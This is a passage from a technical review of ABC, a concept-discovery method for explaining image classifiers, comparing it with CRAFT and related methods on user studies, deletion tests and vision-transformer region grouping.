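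The importance scores come from Visual-TCAV, an earlier method by some of the same researchers. It averages the gradients of the class score as the activations rise from zero to their actual values, then uses the CAV to combine the results. The scores reflect how much a concept contributes, and avoid the all-or-nothing scores that TCAV would give for a ResNet-50 or Inception-V3 at this layer.

In one example, VGG-16 mistook a volcano for a traffic light. The concept that contributed most to the error showed traffic lights hanging from cables, and Visual-TCAV located it on electricity cables in the photograph. The second-largest contributor showed cars on a road. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain too few volcanoes near cities. This is plausible, and erasing the cables from the photograph would be a simple way to test it.

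### The matching game

The main comparison is with *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023), which also uses non-negative matrix factorisation, but on random square patches that it resizes for the network. Fel and colleagues chose plain crops to avoid ACE's filler, reasoning that modern networks see many crops during training. CRAFT can also split an unclear concept by factorising its strongest patches again at an earlier layer.

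In the user study, 216 people answered 40 questions, 20 for each method. Each question showed one image and three groups of five images, and participants chose the group that represented the same concept as the single image. They got one point for selecting only the right group and half a point for selecting it and one other. The average score was 94.91% for ABC and 69.33% for CRAFT. People with and without experience of machine learning did about equally well.

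The difference is large, but it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from cutting images differently, because ABC also filters out incoherent concepts and merges similar ones before the game begins, whereas CRAFT used its default of ten concepts per class. Bianchi and colleagues note that some of CRAFT's concepts overlapped and that participants may have struggled to choose between them.

A rough calculation suggests that overlap explains only part of the gap. When two options are almost identical, a participant scores half a point on average, either by guessing or by selecting both. If CRAFT's other questions were as easy as ABC's, about 57% of its questions would need such a pair to account for the whole gap. With wrong options drawn at random from a class's other nine concepts, each concept would need about three near-duplicates, which seems high. The rest of the gap could come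 from better patches or from the 0.5 filter. Applying the same filter and merging rule to CRAFT's concepts would help separate these effects.

The game also doesn't measure whether the concepts help people understand the classifier. Fel and colleagues tested this for CRAFT by having people study its explanations of a model and then predict the model's answers on new images. They divided each group's accuracy by that of people who had seen no explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

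| Task | ACE | CRAFT, concepts only | CRAFT with heatmaps for each concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a biased model | 1.15 | 1.38 | 1.53 |
| Types of leaf | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Concepts helped most when the model had a bias to discover, and none of the three versions helped with the foxes. ABC's clearer concepts might do better, but its study did not include a prediction task.

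### Deletion with equal areas

Bianchi and colleagues also tested whether the concepts affect the network's output. On 5,000 images from ten classes, they zeroed the pixels where each concept was strongest, starting with the most important concept, and tracked the class score. The curves for ABC and CRAFT were similar, though removing ABC's top concept lowered the score somewhat more than removing CRAFT's.

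For each concept, they zeroed only the pixels above the 95th percentile of its map, which is about 5% of the image, so large concepts have no advantage. The zeroed pixels can still cause missingness bias.

Matching CRAFT is also a modest standard. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) compared several factorisation methods on 500 ImageNet classes with a ResNet-34, but did not test ABC. On its deletion measure, where higher is better, CRAFT scored 0.808 and FACE 0.939.

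### Evidence for cutting by activation

Cutting where activations change is older than ABC. In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) argued that a method should find its segments with the same features it later uses to find concepts. They applied a version of SLIC to the network's activations, but then enlarged the segments and surrounded them with zeros, which brought back the filler problem.

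*Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024) tests this idea more directly. It compares regions cut from the activations with random crops, using the same importance calculation for both. The test removes the most important concepts first and measures the remaining performance, so lower scores are better. Cutting by activation scored 0.102 on one model and 0.094 on another, compared with 0.166 and 0.157 for random crops. This is good evidence that activation-based regions can describe a network more accurately, although it comes from video transformers and ABC selects its regions differently.

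### Patterns that never become candidates

ABC can return only patterns that dominate one of its averaged maps. It can miss a region with weaker activations, which may still affect the class score, especially if the region appears in many places or the later layers give it a large weight. If one map responds to both wheels of a car, ABC keeps only one segment from it, although the other wheel may turn up in another image.

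A highly activated region doesn't necessarily influence the prediction either. Bianchi and colleagues describe the selected regions as those the network pays attention to, but unlike SPACE's Grad-CAM ranking, their selection doesn't use the class score.

The filter creates a further risk for rare patterns, because every concept must have 50 patches. Suppose a shortcut, such as a watermark, appears in 25 of the 500 images and produces one patch in each. The other 25 patches will then show something else. If the watermark patches have a similarity of 0.8 with one another and all other pairs have 0.3, the average over the 1,225 pairs is

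$$\frac{300\times0.8+925\times0.3}{1225}\approx0.42$$

ABC would drop this concept before measuring its importance, because Bianchi and colleagues assume that very infrequent concepts are unlikely to be relevant. That assumption is reasonable for a summary of the class, but a developer looking for hidden biases may care most about a pattern that affects 5% of the images. Scoring the dropped concepts and showing them with their scores would reduce the risk of missing such a pattern.

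### Regions in vision transformers

ABC doesn't yet work with vision transformers, because it needs a layer that outputs feature maps. A transformer represents each small square patch of the image as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Self-attention updates each patch's embedding with information from the others. Many transformers classify the image from an additional embedding, the class token, which collects information from all the patches. Transformer activations can also be negative, so ordinary non-negative factorisation does not apply.

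Several recent methods group these patches into regions. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, apply k-means to the patch embeddings of a single image in CLIP. They then block attention to one cluster at every layer and measure how far the match between the image and a class name falls. If $s$ is the original match and $s_k$ is the match without cluster $k$, the cluster's importance is

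$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j(s-s_j)}$$

Blocking attention removes a region without adding filler. On ImageNet, deleting pixels in order of these scores left an average accuracy of 18.1%, compared with 24.6% for the next best method. Like Explain Any Concept, this method explains one image at a time and does not link regions across images.

Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalars*, group embeddings across images. They average the embeddings within blocks of patches, reduce the averages to fewer dimensions, and cluster them with HDBSCAN, which doesn't need a preset number of clusters. However, the blocks are fixed squares, so the network doesn't influence how the image is divided.

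The closest equivalent to ABC's cutting step is in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026), which uses agglomerative clustering to group an image's patches by how strongly they attend to one another and how close together they are. Liao and colleagues use the resulting regions to train a sparse autoencoder on a model that processes images and text. At one layer, the average overlap between the autoencoder's features and coherent image regions rose from 0.516 to 0.594.

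A harder problem is that a patch embedding may encode much more than the patch. Akash and colleagues tried to decompose a transformer's patch embeddings into concepts generated by a language model. Embeddings rebuilt from these concepts preserved 98% of the predictions, but many concepts appeared in the wrong places. "Large ears", for example, covered an elephant's whole head. Deleting concepts had almost no effect, partly because the class token already contained information from the image.

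Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured this mixing in transformers designed to explain their answers through parts of an image. When they replaced a part with a flat colour, existing models still assigned it 75% to 95% of its original evidence, which must have come from elsewhere in the image. When the models had to process each part separately, accuracy on bird species fell by 33 to 82 percentage points.

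This makes it risky to embed a segment by averaging the patches it overlaps, as Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) do for transformers in *ConEx*. They limit their explanations of single images to CNNs and call the transformer case an open challenge. Passing each cropped patch through the network separately, as ABC does, would keep out information from the rest of the image. But Tomczyk and colleagues' results suggest that a transformer may respond very differently to a part on its own, so the resulting concepts might not match those it uses for the full image.
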